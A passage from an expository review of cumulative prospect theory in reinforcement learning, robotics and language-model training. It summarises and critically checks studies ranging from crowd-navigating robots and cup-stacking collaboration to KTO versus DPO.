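The trading experiment varied the reference point. The agent traded Bitcoin against the dollar on price data from May 2018 to March 2022, and at each step it could bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stay out of the market. Its reward was the logarithm of the change in its portfolio's value. Training took 100 episodes of 25 steps, in batches of five, and the reported curves are medians over ten runs. A lower reference point led to higher CPT-values, as did a lower exponent in the utility function.

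Both results would appear even if the agents traded identically. Lowering the reference point turns losses into gains and makes existing gains larger, so it raises the CPT-value of any fixed policy. Lowering the exponent has a similar effect when returns are small, as Lepel and Barakat note. A gain of 0.05 has a utility of 0.07 with an exponent of 0.88 and 0.17 with an exponent of 0.6. Testing whether the reference point changes how the agent trades would require comparing the agent's positions, or the distributions of its actual profits, across reference points. The effect could be large, since in the bandit with a sure 2, moving the reference point from 0 to 5 is enough to make the 1992 agent gamble.

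In all these experiments, the designer supplies the reference point, the utility functions and the weighting functions. The agent learns about its environment from samples, but not about the people whose preferences it is supposed to follow. Lepel and Barakat suggest taking the functions from experts, surveys or earlier behavioural studies, and leave estimating them from human data to future work. The estimates would have to be precise in some cases. In the loss bandit, lowering the weight of an even chance from 0.454 to 0.446 changes which arm the 1992 agent prefers.

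## Robots among people: holding a risk attitude or predicting one

Lepel and Barakat's agents trade, store electricity and cross grids without interacting with people. A robot on a pavement or at a junction meets people who face risks of their own, and its designer can use CPT in two ways. The robot can maximise a CPT-value itself, so that it weighs risks roughly as a person would, as in *Deep CPT-RL* (Markowitz, Chau and Wang, 2021). Or it can keep an ordinary objective and use CPT only to predict what the people around it will do, as in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020).

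### Retraining the last layer of a network

SPSA, the method that Prashanth and colleagues used for traffic lights, gives slope estimates that are too noisy to train a deep neural network from scratch. Markowitz and colleagues therefore train their robot in two stages. They first train the network to maximise expected reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. They then freeze every layer except the last, reset that layer to random values, and use SPSA to train it to raise the CPT-value of whole episodes.

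The frozen layers turn images of the scene into 512 features, and the last layer turns those features into preferences among 33 motions. Going by the published dimensions, the last layer holds about 17,000 of the network's 1.7 million weights, so SPSA adjusts only about 1% of them. But the network learned its features while maximising expected reward, so it may have discarded details of the scene that matter only for rare outcomes, and the second stage can't recover them.

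The test environment is CrowdSim, a simulator in which a robot crosses a space full of moving pedestrians to reach a goal 10 units away. The pedestrians follow a fixed rule for avoiding one another, but they can't see the robot, so it has to do all the avoiding itself. An episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, hits a pedestrian or runs out of time. If $p$ is the distance gained towards the goal and $T$ the time taken, the return is

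$$X=0.1\,p-0.02\,T .$$

A collision carries no penalty of its own, although it prevents the robot from making further progress.

Markowitz and colleagues retrained the last layer with three objectives: the average return, the CPT-value, and the CVaR of the worst 25% of episodes. Each agent got 1,500 updates and the same amount of data. They then ran 5,000 tests with 10 pedestrians, as in training, and another 5,000 with 11 to 15:

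| Pedestrians | Training objective | Average return | Return exceeded in 99% of runs | Average speed | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Average | 0.418 | −0.172 | 0.661 | 29.4% |
| 10 | CPT-value | 0.432 | −0.085 | 0.631 | 34.3% |
| 10 | CVaR | 0.262 | −0.029 | 0.617 | 2.8% |
| 11–15 | Average | 0.358 | −0.066 | 0.640 | 18.8% |
| 11–15 | CPT-value | 0.375 | −0.123 | 0.605 | 24.0% |
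| 11–15 | CVaR | 0.239 | −0.020 | 0.621 | 1.8% |

Markowitz and colleagues conclude that the CPT agent has fewer bad outcomes than the average-return agent and that its best outcomes are only slightly worse. The results with 10 pedestrians support this. The CPT agent moves about 5% more slowly, but it reaches the goal more often and does better in its worst 1% of runs. The researchers write that the differences persist in the harder test, but there the CPT agent does worse in its worst 1% of runs, at −0.123 compared with −0.066 for the average-return agent.

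The CPT agent also earns a higher average return than the agent trained to maximise average return. This suggests that the baseline, like the Q-learning agent in the grids of Ramasubramanian and colleagues, had not finished learning. The gap of 0.014 is several times the standard error of the tests, but that error does not measure how much results would vary between training runs.

The reference point may explain part of the result. Markowitz and colleagues let it vary with the robot's progress, from 0.5 for a robot that gets nowhere to 0.2 for one that reaches the goal, so that an agent can't look good by crashing early and saving time. Subtracting this reference point from the return gives

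$$X-x_0=0.13\,p-0.02\,T-0.5 .$$

Progress is now worth 30% more relative to time. An agent that maximised the average of $X-x_0$, with no loss aversion or probability weighting, would also have a reason to go more slowly and get further. The average-return agent had no such incentive. A baseline trained on the average of $X-x_0$ would have separated the effect of CPT from the effect of revaluing progress.

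What counts as a bad outcome also matters. A robot that hits a pedestrian immediately has a return of about 0, while one that wastes 10 units of time first has a return of −0.2. The lowest returns therefore go to robots that waste time, and an agent can improve its worst 1% of returns without hitting fewer people. The CVaR agent has the highest worst-case returns in the table but almost never reaches its goal. The collision rate would be a better measure of pedestrian safety. The share of runs that reach the goal is only a rough substitute, because some of the other runs may have ended in a timeout rather than a collision.

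### One weighting function instead of two

A year later Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, trained entire networks on a risk-sensitive objective, with no need for a second stage. CPT inspired the objective, but it is simpler:

$$J=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}u(x)\,\frac{d}{dx}\,w\bigl(P(X\le x)\bigr)\,dx .$$

A single function $w$ distorts the probability of getting a given outcome or worse, for both gains and losses, whereas the standard CPT-value uses a separate integral and weighting function for each. With only one function, the weights always sum to 1, as they do in CVaR and other distortion risk measures, but the utility function here can be nonlinear.

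The simplification can reverse a choice. Suppose $w$ is the 1992 curve for losses, which gives the worse half of an even gamble a weight of 0.454. The better half then gets the remaining 0.546, whereas the 1992 curve for gains gives it 0.421. Offered a sure 2 or an even chance of 5 or 0, the agent values the gamble at 2.25 and the sure amount at 1.84, so it gambles. The CPT agent with the 1992 parameters takes the sure 2.

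The training rule also leaves out terms that do not average to zero. It multiplies each episode's utility by the slope of $w$ at that episode's rank, and makes the episode's actions more or less likely in proportion. Markowitz and colleagues derive it by dropping every term that pairs one episode's return with another episode's actions, on the grounds that such terms average to zero. That would be true if the episodes were in random order, but the algorithm sorts them by return, and an episode's actions affect its rank. In the earlier bandit with returns of 10, 21 and 9, the exact gradient is close to zero when the agent takes the risky arm three times in four. With the same weights, the simplified rule gives 0.92 for the safe arm and 1.11 for the risky one, so it would push the agent past the best mixture.

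The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of tasks from OpenAI in which simulated robots move among obstacles. There are no people in it. Markowitz and colleagues trained agents on expected reward, on the CPT objective of Tversky and Kahneman, on a pessimistic weighting that gives the worse half of episodes 69% of the weight, and on an optimistic one that gives it 31%. Each objective had five training runs. These are the CPT-values that the agents reached in three of the tasks, which involve driving to a goal, pressing buttons and pushing a box:

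| Training objective | Goal | Button | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 3.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| CPT | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Optimistic weighting | −0.3 | −2.6 | −0.2 |
| Pessimistic weighting | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.5 |

The pessimistic agents had the highest CPT-value in all three tasks, well above that of the agents trained on CPT. They also had the highest expected reward and beat the optimistic agents on the optimistic measure. Each of these results would have been impossible if every agent had found the best policy for its own objective.

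Markowitz and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Emphasising bad episodes mostly teaches an agent what to avoid, which keeps its actions varied for longer, so it explores more and is less likely to settle on a mediocre policy. So in deep networks, the choice of objective affects how well an agent learns as well as what it is trained to maximise. The same effect might account for the 2021 robot's higher average return, which would otherwise be hard to explain. A designer therefore can't infer from a trained robot's caution that caution scores best under its objective.

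### A robot that expects people to be cautious

Kwon and colleagues leave the robot's own objective alone. Their robot maximises its expected reward, and to do so it needs the probability of each action its human partner might take. The usual assumption in robotics is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose action $a$ with probability

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\theta R(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\theta R(a')}},$$

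where $R(a)$ is the expected reward of the action to the person and $\theta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best one. At $\theta=0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\theta$ grows the best action becomes nearly certain. With two actions, this model can never give the worse one a probability above one half. When most people choose the option with the lower expected reward, the best it can do is predict a coin toss.

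The alternative replaces $R(a)$ with the CPT-value of each action. (Kwon and colleagues also rescale the decision weights to sum to 1, a step that isn't in the 1992 theory.) This model has six parameters instead of one and can predict that most people will take the worse option.

Kwon and colleagues first compared the two models on a driving problem. Thirty online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would pay a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a smaller penalty. The chance of a red light was 95% in one version and 5% in the other. The researchers also varied the time limit and how much participants knew about that chance.

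Most people stopped in every version, although accelerating had the higher expected reward when the chance of a red light was 5%. The two models predicted the choices equally well in the 95% version, but the CPT model did much better in the 5% version. Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy by the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is lower when predicted frequencies are closer to observed ones. Over all versions, it averaged −5.7 for the CPT model and −3.3 for the noisily rational model. In separate questions where one option was far better than the other, 93% of choices were optimal, so the CPT model should matter mainly when the expected rewards are close.

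In the second task, a person and a robot arm stacked five cups into a tower together. A stable tower was worth 20 points. An unstable one was worth 105 but collapsed 80% of the time, for an expected value of 21. The robot had to predict which tower the person was trying to build, because the two designs required different cups and a wrong prediction would make it reach for a cup that the person wanted.

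In an online version with 50 participants, a large majority chose the stable tower. The noisily rational model could predict at best an even split, and the measure of accuracy was −1.3 for that model and −8.7 for the CPT model. Ten members of the Stanford community then worked with the real robot. After ten practice rounds, each built one tower with the robot using the CPT model and one with the robot using the noisily rational model. They built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisily rational robot often reached for the wrong cup and had to replan, which delayed the work.

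People finished faster with the CPT robot, and its arm travelled a shorter distance. Kwon and colleagues treat the shorter distance as a sign of safety because interference forced the arm to take detours. They report the difference in distance as significant at the 5% level, but with ten participants, the $t$ value of 2.24 is just below the 2.26 needed for a two-sided test. On seven-point scales, participants rated the CPT robot as more efficient, and their preference for working with it was close to significant. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the work and how well the robot understood or predicted them also favoured the CPT robot, but not significantly.

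### How much of this is due to CPT?

The accuracy figures for driving and cup stacking measure how well each model reproduces the same human choices it was fitted to, which gives a model with six parameters an advantage. The significance tests also treat parameter sets, rather than people, as observations. Kwon and colleagues drew 30 sets for each model, so the test for the 50 online participants has 29 degrees of freedom. It shows that the models differ, but not that the result would hold for another 50 people.

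An additional experiment with 17 players avoids both problems. Each player crossed two mazes while uncertain which of two reward layouts applied. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the player's route through one maze and tested them on the other. The CPT model predicted the second route better. Twelve players chose a 5% chance of 25 over a sure 2. Fifteen preferred a sure 0.9, with a small chance of slightly more, to 1.6 with a 5% chance of losing 10. The majority chose the lower expected reward in both cases, taking a risk in the first and avoiding one in the second. CPT with the 1992 parameters predicts both choices. It assigns a value of 2.24 to the 5% chance of 25, 1.84 to the sure 2, and a negative value to the option with the possible loss of 10.

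For the cups, the same parameters give the wrong prediction. The stable tower has a CPT-value of $20^{0.88}=14.0$. The unstable tower has a higher value, $0.261\times105^{0.88}=15.7$, because the weighting function inflates its 20% chance of standing. A robot using the 1992 medians would therefore have predicted the unstable tower, as the noisily rational robot did. Without probability weighting, the unstable tower would be worth only $0.2\times105^{0.88}=12.0$, and the robot would have correctly predicted the stable one. The CPT robot succeeded because Kwon and colleagues fitted its parameters to people's choices. An expected-utility model with a curved utility function could have made the same prediction with fewer parameters.

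The experiments show that a robot works better with people when it can predict their caution. But they compare CPT with a model that can't represent caution at all, so they can't show that people's caution has the form CPT gives it.

The same gap affects a model of real traffic. In *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019) used CPT to predict whether a driver entering a roundabout would pull out in front of a car already on it. Their data were 67 recorded encounters. They first learned what drivers value, such as a steady speed and a safe distance. They then used the difference between the two cars' arrival times to estimate the chance that the other car would give way. Last, they fitted the curvature of the utility function and the weighting function to the drivers' decisions.

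The fitted weighting parameter was 0.67, close to the 1992 values, but the utility exponent was 0.98, which makes the utility function almost a straight line. The model has no losses, so loss aversion plays no role. It predicted 95.45% of decisions correctly, compared with 81.82% for a simple rule based on arrival times. These percentages would fit 21 and 18 correct predictions out of 22, which would be a difference of three encounters. A neural network reached 97% when one-second pieces of the same encounter could appear in both the training and the test data, but only 65% on new encounters. Sun and colleagues did not test an expected-utility model, so we can't tell from their results whether distorting the probabilities improved the predictions.

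### Merging in front of a cautious driver

A robot can hold a risk attitude and predict the same attitude in others, and either can change what it does. Suppose a robot car wants to merge in front of a human driver. The driver can slow down, which is a certain loss of 3, or hold speed. The driver believes that if they hold speed, there is a 2% chance that the robot will pull out anyway and force an emergency stop, which is a loss of 100. The expected loss from holding speed is 2, so a driver who minimised expected loss would hold speed. With the 1992 parameters, slowing down has a CPT-value of −5.9 and holding speed has a CPT-value of −8.1, so a driver described by CPT slows down.

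The robot faces a similar choice. It can wait, at a cost of 3, or merge, which costs nothing if the driver slows down and 100 if the driver doesn't. Suppose that a CPT model fitted to earlier encounters predicts that drivers like this one slow down 98% of the time. Merging then has an expected cost of 2 and a CPT-value of −8.1. A noisily rational model would give slowing down a probability of one half at most, and merging would have an expected cost of at least 50. Combining the two objectives with the two predictions gives four robots:

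| Robot's objective | Predicts with the noisily rational model | Predicts with CPT |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Waits | Merges |
| CPT-value | Waits | Waits |

Sharing an attitude with someone can make it harder to coordinate with them. The robot that predicts the driver's caution but doesn't share it merges into the gap. The robot that also shares it makes the same prediction but waits, so the driver slows down for a car that doesn't move, and both lose 3.

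A robot that adopts a bold driver's risk attitude could be dangerous. Kwon and colleagues describe an autonomous car trying to turn left across the path of a driver who may speed up to beat a red light. The car waits if it predicts the driver's boldness, but it might turn if it also adopted the driver's risk attitude. Kwon and colleagues therefore distinguish their method from making a robot risk-averse in every situation.

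A robot that only predicts people needs a model that matches their behaviour, and its designer can check the match without deciding whether the behaviour is sensible. A designer who gives the robot the same risk attitude must also judge whether that attitude is a good basis for the robot's own decisions. Prediction still leaves the designer with a moral choice, because the merging robot benefits from the driver's nervousness and its objective ignores how the driver feels about being cut off. If many robots behaved this way, drivers would also learn that the chance of a car pulling out is far above 2%, and designers would have to refit the robot's model of them.

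### Experiments since 2025

More recent work mostly concerns prediction. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, built an agent that uses CPT to model and adapt to its partner's attitude to risk, which it doesn't know in advance. It coordinated better with risk-sensitive partners, and complied better with their risk preferences, than an agent that assumed its partner was rational. The partners were simulated, so the result shows that the method helps if people really have biases of this kind. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary experiments on robot navigation in which CPT helped a robot learn a reward function from the preferences of risk-sensitive users.

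*Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied real people, but with a robot that did not use CPT. Ten participants held the handle of a robot that would either help them reach a target or push them sideways. A screen showed the probability of a push, which ranged from 10% to 90%. Before each movement, participants could relax or brace against a push. Bracing took effort, but participants who relaxed would miss the target if the robot pushed them.

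Five participants braced almost regardless of the probability of a push. The other five braced more often as a push became more likely. When the probability was 10%, these five typically braced in fewer than 10% of trials, and when it was 90%, more than half of them braced in more than 90% of trials. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a distorted perception of probability that is broadly consistent with CPT. But CPT's 1992 weighting function overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones, which is the opposite pattern.

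The pattern could also arise without any distortion of probabilities. In their model, reaching the target is worth 1, missing it costs 1, and bracing has an effort cost estimated for each person. One participant, whose effort cost was 1.30, should brace only if the weight given to a push exceeds 0.65. Even with accurate probabilities, that person should rarely brace when the chance of a push is 10% and nearly always when it is 90%. The fitted weighting functions also differ in direction, inflating a 10% chance to between 0.33 and 0.45 for three of the five participants and deflating it to 0.05 or less for the other two. The estimates changed substantially when the fitting procedure started from different values, and a logistic regression with two parameters described the choices about as well as CPT with four.

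The participants' explanations suggest that attitudes to risk only partly accounted for their choices. One who always braced said, "I trust myself more than the robot". Another cared only about succeeding and didn't mind the effort. A robot can predict both people by keeping a separate model of each, and it could update its model of the first person if they came to trust it. A robot that maximises a CPT-value on behalf of the people around it would need a single set of parameters, and in this small group no single set would have described both the people who always braced and those who responded to the odds.

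## Learning from human choices and feedback with a prospect-theory model

Kwon and colleagues' robots predicted people's choices between outcomes with known values. A robot that learns from people's choices or ratings usually also has to infer how much they value the outcomes. Each choice depends on both the person's values and their attitude to risk, so a learning algorithm with the wrong model of risk can infer the wrong values.

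### How a rare accident can look worse than it is

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short corridor, where it has a 1% chance of bumping into someone, or a detour that adds 2 minutes. Its user considers a collision as bad as a 100-minute delay, but the robot doesn't know this. The expected loss in the corridor is 1 minute, so a user who minimised expected loss would send the robot that way. A user with the 1992 parameters gives the collision a weight of 0.040. The corridor has a CPT-value of −5.1 and the detour −4.1, so the user chooses the detour.

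A learner that assumes expected utility, and counts delays at face value, has to conclude that a collision is at least as bad as a 200-minute delay, because 1% of anything less would be below 2 minutes. If it sees many such choices with detours of different lengths, it finds that the user switches to the corridor when the detour exceeds about 2.56 minutes, and it estimates the cost of a collision at 256 minutes. This estimate reproduces every choice that involves a 1% risk, but it fails when the risk changes:

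| Chance of a collision | Longest detour the user accepts (minutes) | Longest detour the learner predicts (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 13 | 26 |
| 50% | 41 | 128 |
| 100% | 100 | 256 |

The robot would make a 120-minute detour to avoid a 50% chance of a collision, although its user would rather have a certain collision than wait that long. If the learner had been trained only on choices with 50% chances, it would instead have underestimated how bad a collision is, treating it as equivalent to an 82-minute delay. The direction of the error depends on which probabilities are in the training data.

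### When choices can separate values from risk attitudes

The last row of the table suggests asking the user to choose between a certain collision and a certain delay. Probability weighting leaves certainty unchanged, so these choices show directly that the user considers a collision as bad as a 100-minute delay. Once the robot knows this and the shape of the utility function, it can use the choices at 1% to infer how much weight the user gives to a 1% chance. Choices about 1% risks alone aren't enough to determine both this weight and how bad the user considers a collision.

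The learner also has to know what the user believes the probabilities are. A user who wrongly believes the chance of a collision is 4%, and doesn't distort it, makes the same choices as one who knows it is 1% but gives it a weight of 0.04. Telling both users the true figure would change only the first user's choices.

Separating the curvature of the utility function from the rewards is harder. Suppose that for one user each minute of delay carries a penalty of 1, and the utility function has an exponent of 0.88. Another user has a linear utility function, but each extra minute matters a little less, so $m$ minutes of delay carry a penalty of $m^{0.88}$. If the second user's collision penalty is also the first user's raised to the power 0.88, the two users make identical choices in every gamble. A learner can estimate the exponent only by assuming something about the reward, for example that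 it is proportional to the delay.

Loss aversion raises a similar problem. When all outcomes are losses, $\lambda$ affects only how consistently a noisy chooser picks the better option, so doubling it has the same effect as doubling the chooser's reliability parameter. The learner needs gambles that mix gains and losses, and even these may not be enough. If progress always counts as a gain and a collision always as a loss, the learner can't distinguish a high $\lambda$ from a strong dislike of collisions. It would help to observe choices where the same outcome is above the reference point in one situation and below it in another.

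### Experiments with simulated people

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) combined it with prospect theory. The usual prospect-theory utility function is infinitely steep at the reference point, which slows learning or makes it unstable, so the paper introduced a curve with the same general shape but a limited slope. Learning converged faster with this curve, both for an agent learning to act and for an observer inferring the agent's values.

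*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) inferred the rewards of two interacting agents that followed CPT and reasoned only a limited number of steps about each other. Its estimates correlated more strongly with the true rewards than those of a standard risk-neutral method. But the standard method also didn't model the limits on the agents' reasoning, and it analysed each agent separately as if the other's path were already known, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from CPT.

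Tung and colleagues tested more directly whether a learner confuses values with risk attitudes. In their simulation, a robot meets pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces, and chooses among seven actions such as slowing down or turning left. They simulated each action 50 times in each scene and used the 50 results as its distribution of outcomes. The true reward is a weighted sum of five features:

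| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Progress towards the goal | 0.30 |
| Distance kept from pedestrians | 0.10 |
| Smoothness of the path | 0.05 |
| Pedestrians forced off their course | −0.20 |
| Collisions | −0.25 |

Simulated users then compared pairs of actions. One user followed expected utility, a second followed CPT with the 1992 parameters, and a third had stronger biases, with a utility exponent of 0.80, a $\lambda$ of 3 and a weighting parameter of 0.50. Users chose using the noisily rational model, with the value of each action in place of its expected reward. One learner assumed expected utility and estimated only the five feature weights, while the other assumed CPT and also estimated its parameters.

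The researchers measured regret, the difference in value between the action the user would choose and the action the learned model chose, in scenes that were not in the training data. For the expected-utility user, the expected-utility learner had lower regret because the CPT learner's extra parameters only made learning less efficient. For both CPT users, the CPT learner's regret fell steadily as it saw more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher.

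Tung and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the CPT learner can separate reward weights from risk attitudes. Regret doesn't test that directly, because a learner with the wrong reward weights can still choose the right actions if errors in its risk parameters offset them. A better test would compare the estimated feature weights with the true ones, or change the outcome probabilities after training, as in the delivery example.

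Unsurprisingly, each learner also did best with users whose choices came from its own model. The expected-utility learner had no curvature or loss aversion, so the results don't show whether probability weighting was the important addition. A third learner with an S-shaped utility function and undistorted probabilities would have helped answer this.

Each action is simulated only 50 times, so a collision with a true probability of 1% never happens in about 60% of batches, and neither the simulated user nor the learner can then take it into account. When it does happen, its estimated probability is at least 2%. The researchers also used the 1992 values of 0.61 and 0.69 in Prelec's weighting formula instead of the original one. Prelec's formula gives a 2% chance of a loss a weight of 0.077, compared with 0.062 in the original, so the simulated user with the "1992" parameters distorts small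 probabilities more than Tversky and Kahneman's median student did.

All the users were simulated, and Tung and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. People might contradict themselves or misjudge the probabilities, and their choices might not fit either model.

### KTO: learning from single labels

Prospect theory has also influenced the training of language models. Developers commonly ask people which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) requires only a label that marks a single response as desirable or undesirable. Such labels are cheaper to collect than comparisons.

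For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the method minimises the average of $\lambda_y-v(x,y)$ over the training data, where

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\bigl(\beta(r-z_0)\bigr)&\text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\bigl(\beta(z_0-r)\bigr)&\text{if } y \text{ is undesirable,}\end{cases}$$

$$r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} .$$

The first ingredient is the implied reward $r$, which measures how much more probable the response is under the model being trained than under a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. If a response has 200 tokens (the pieces of text that the model generates one at a time) and each has become 5% more probable, $r$ is about 10.

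The reference point $z_0$ is the average implied reward of the responses that the current model would write. Sampling new responses for every update would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from the training batch. They pair each prompt with a response to a different prompt, average the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and set the average to zero if it is negative.

The function $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. It replaces prospect theory's power function, which caused numerical instability. $\beta$ determines how quickly the curve flattens. With $\beta=0.1$, $z_0=2$ and both $\lambda$s at 1, the response with $r=10$ has a value of 0.69 if desirable and 0.31 if undesirable, so the losses are 0.31 and 0.69 respectively.

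The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable responses count. The $\lambda_y$ term in the loss equals $\lambda_D$ for responses labeled desirable and $\lambda_U$ for those labeled undesirable, and it only keeps the loss from being negative.

### What KTO keeps and what it drops

KTO keeps a reference point and an S-shaped value function, which is concave for gains and convex for losses. If two desirable responses start at the reference point and $\beta=0.1$, raising both implied rewards by 10 gives a total value of 1.46, while raising one by 20 and leaving the other unchanged gives 1.38. KTO is therefore risk-averse in gains, in the sense that it favours moderate improvements to many desirable responses over a large improvement to a few.

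The reference point $z_0$ has a smaller role in KTO than in prospect theory. The label determines the direction of learning, so an update always pushes the probability of a desirable response up and that of an undesirable one down. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that a model can't make progress by raising implied rewards indiscriminately, because $z_0$ would rise too. However, they treat $z_0$ as a constant when they compute the gradient, so it affects only how strongly each example influences the update. A higher $z_0$ keeps highly probable desirable responses influential for longer and makes undesirable responses with implied rewards below it lose their influence sooner.

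Loss aversion is optional and depends on how a response is labeled, not on where its implied reward falls relative to the reference point $z_0$. A response labeled desirable keeps the weight $\lambda_D$ even if its implied reward is below $z_0$. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the weights match $\lambda$ in prospect theory only once training has moved all desirable responses above the reference point and all undesirable ones below it.

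By default, both weights are 1, which means no loss aversion. When one kind of label is more common than the other, the researchers recommend weights that give desirable responses between 1 and 1.5 times the total influence of undesirable ones. This is the opposite of loss aversion, although they suggest that giving undesirable responses more influence may be better for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

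KTO drops probability weighting. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that people don't see the full probability distribution of a language model's responses, so they have no probabilities to distort. They also write that people's value function for text almost certainly differs from their value function for monetary gambles.

### Does the prospect-theory shape help?

In their original experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO performed about as well as DPO when both followed supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the model imitates good responses. Without that stage, KTO did better on the larger family of models, Llama, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters. Human judges preferred the KTO model's responses to the reference responses in 72.9% of 214 comparisons, compared with 62.1% for DPO.

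They also changed parts of the loss to find out which ones mattered. These are the scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, after training the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same data:

| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
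| KTO with a value function concave everywhere | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight-line value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with half the weight on desirable responses | 47.0 | 30.5 |

Replacing the S-shaped curve with a concave one removed most or all of KTO's advantage over DPO. This supports using the S-shaped curve, but its advantage may have little to do with human psychology. If a desirable response has an implied reward 40 below the reference point, KTO gives it 7% of the maximum influence on an update, whereas the concave version gives it 98%. A response with such a low implied reward may be mislabeled, and KTO mostly ignores it. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that tolerance of noisy labels helps explain the results, but they warn that KTO may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

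The setting in the last row of the table is the closest to human loss aversion, since it weights undesirable responses twice as much as desirable ones. It did worse than the default on both tests.

In theory, single labels can also contain information that comparisons lack. Suppose one person values two responses at 3 and 2, and another values them at −2 and −3. The difference is 1 for both people, so a standard model of preferences predicts the same choices, even though the first person likes both responses and the second dislikes both. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons don't identify prospect-theory values when the reference point is fixed. But most of their training data came from comparisons, with the preferred response labelled desirable and the other undesirable. Those labels don't show whether a person liked both responses or neither, so the extra information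 that single labels can contain doesn't explain KTO's results on that data.

### Later comparisons with DPO

An independent comparison found no clear advantage for KTO. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained models from the Qwen 2.5 family on mathematics problems, changing only the training method. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems that the models solved:

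| Model size (parameters) | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34.0 | 33.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 49.1 | 51.2 |
| 3 billion | 14.4 | 15.3 |
| 7 billion | 83.9 | 80.2 |

The low scores at 3 billion parameters come mostly from answers in the wrong format. In a larger test at 1.5 billion parameters, with five training runs per method, KTO averaged 50.5% and DPO 49.8%. None of the 19 alternatives to DPO was significantly better after a correction for multiple comparisons. With only five runs, the uncertainty is about ±3 points, so KTO could still be modestly better or worse than DPO in this set-up. The standard deviation of KTO's score across runs was about 2 points, which suggests that small differences in the original experiments, such as the 4-point effect of the reference point, could be partly due to chance.

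Li's results also have limits. The preference data were synthetic, and both methods used the same learning rate, as in the original comparison, although Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a rate 2 to 10 times higher for KTO than for DPO. On general reasoning tests outside the training data, the KTO and DPO models differed by only 0.2 points. *Insights into Alignment* (2025), an evaluation of DPO and its variants on 13 benchmarks, likewise found that the methods' benefits depended on the task, with clearer gains in mathematics than in complex reasoning.

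Two of KTO's creators later returned to the probability weights that KTO omits. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) argue that people overestimate the chance of extreme responses from a language model, and that training should account for this. Their method changes DPO, KTO and similar algorithms by regularly replacing the reference model with a recent version of the model in training, and by limiting the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token to between 0.22 and 4.48.

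Models usually learn to follow instructions better when trained on fresh samples of their own responses than on a fixed data set. With the new method, models trained on fixed data did about as well as those trained on fresh samples, as judged by GPT-4.1. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, a step that does not distort probabilities.

Liu and colleagues prove that the limit on probability ratios used in standard reinforcement learning algorithms is a special case of sampling with CPT-like weights, in which fixed thresholds replace the random ones that represent people's distorted perception. They chose thresholds of 0.22 and 4.48 because these values worked best, rather than to match measurements of people. They assume that the weighting curve for money also applies to text, and they consider it intractable to measure how people perceive probabilities over so many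 possible responses.

### Why KTO doesn't imply human attitudes to risk

Suppose a user asks a language model whether to take a guaranteed payoff of 2 or a gamble with equal chances of 5 and nothing. KTO makes whichever answer the people labeling the training data mark as desirable more probable. The amounts and probabilities appear only in the text of the prompt and response. KTO's value function applies to a ratio of the model's own probabilities, so its curvature doesn't represent an attitude to winning 2 or 5.

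Agents that maximise a CPT-value apply their utility functions to the returns of their own actions, whereas KTO averages values over a fixed set of labelled responses. KTO may teach a model to give cautious advice if people reward such advice, but DPO could do the same with comparisons that favour caution.

Ethayarajh and colleagues call this class of training methods human-aware losses, a name that can also suggest more than their definition requires. The value function must never decrease and must act on an implied reward relative to a reference point, but it doesn't need loss aversion or an S-shaped curve. DPO belongs to the class even though its value function is concave everywhere and so lacks the risk-seeking shape for losses. The straight-line version of KTO would qualify too.

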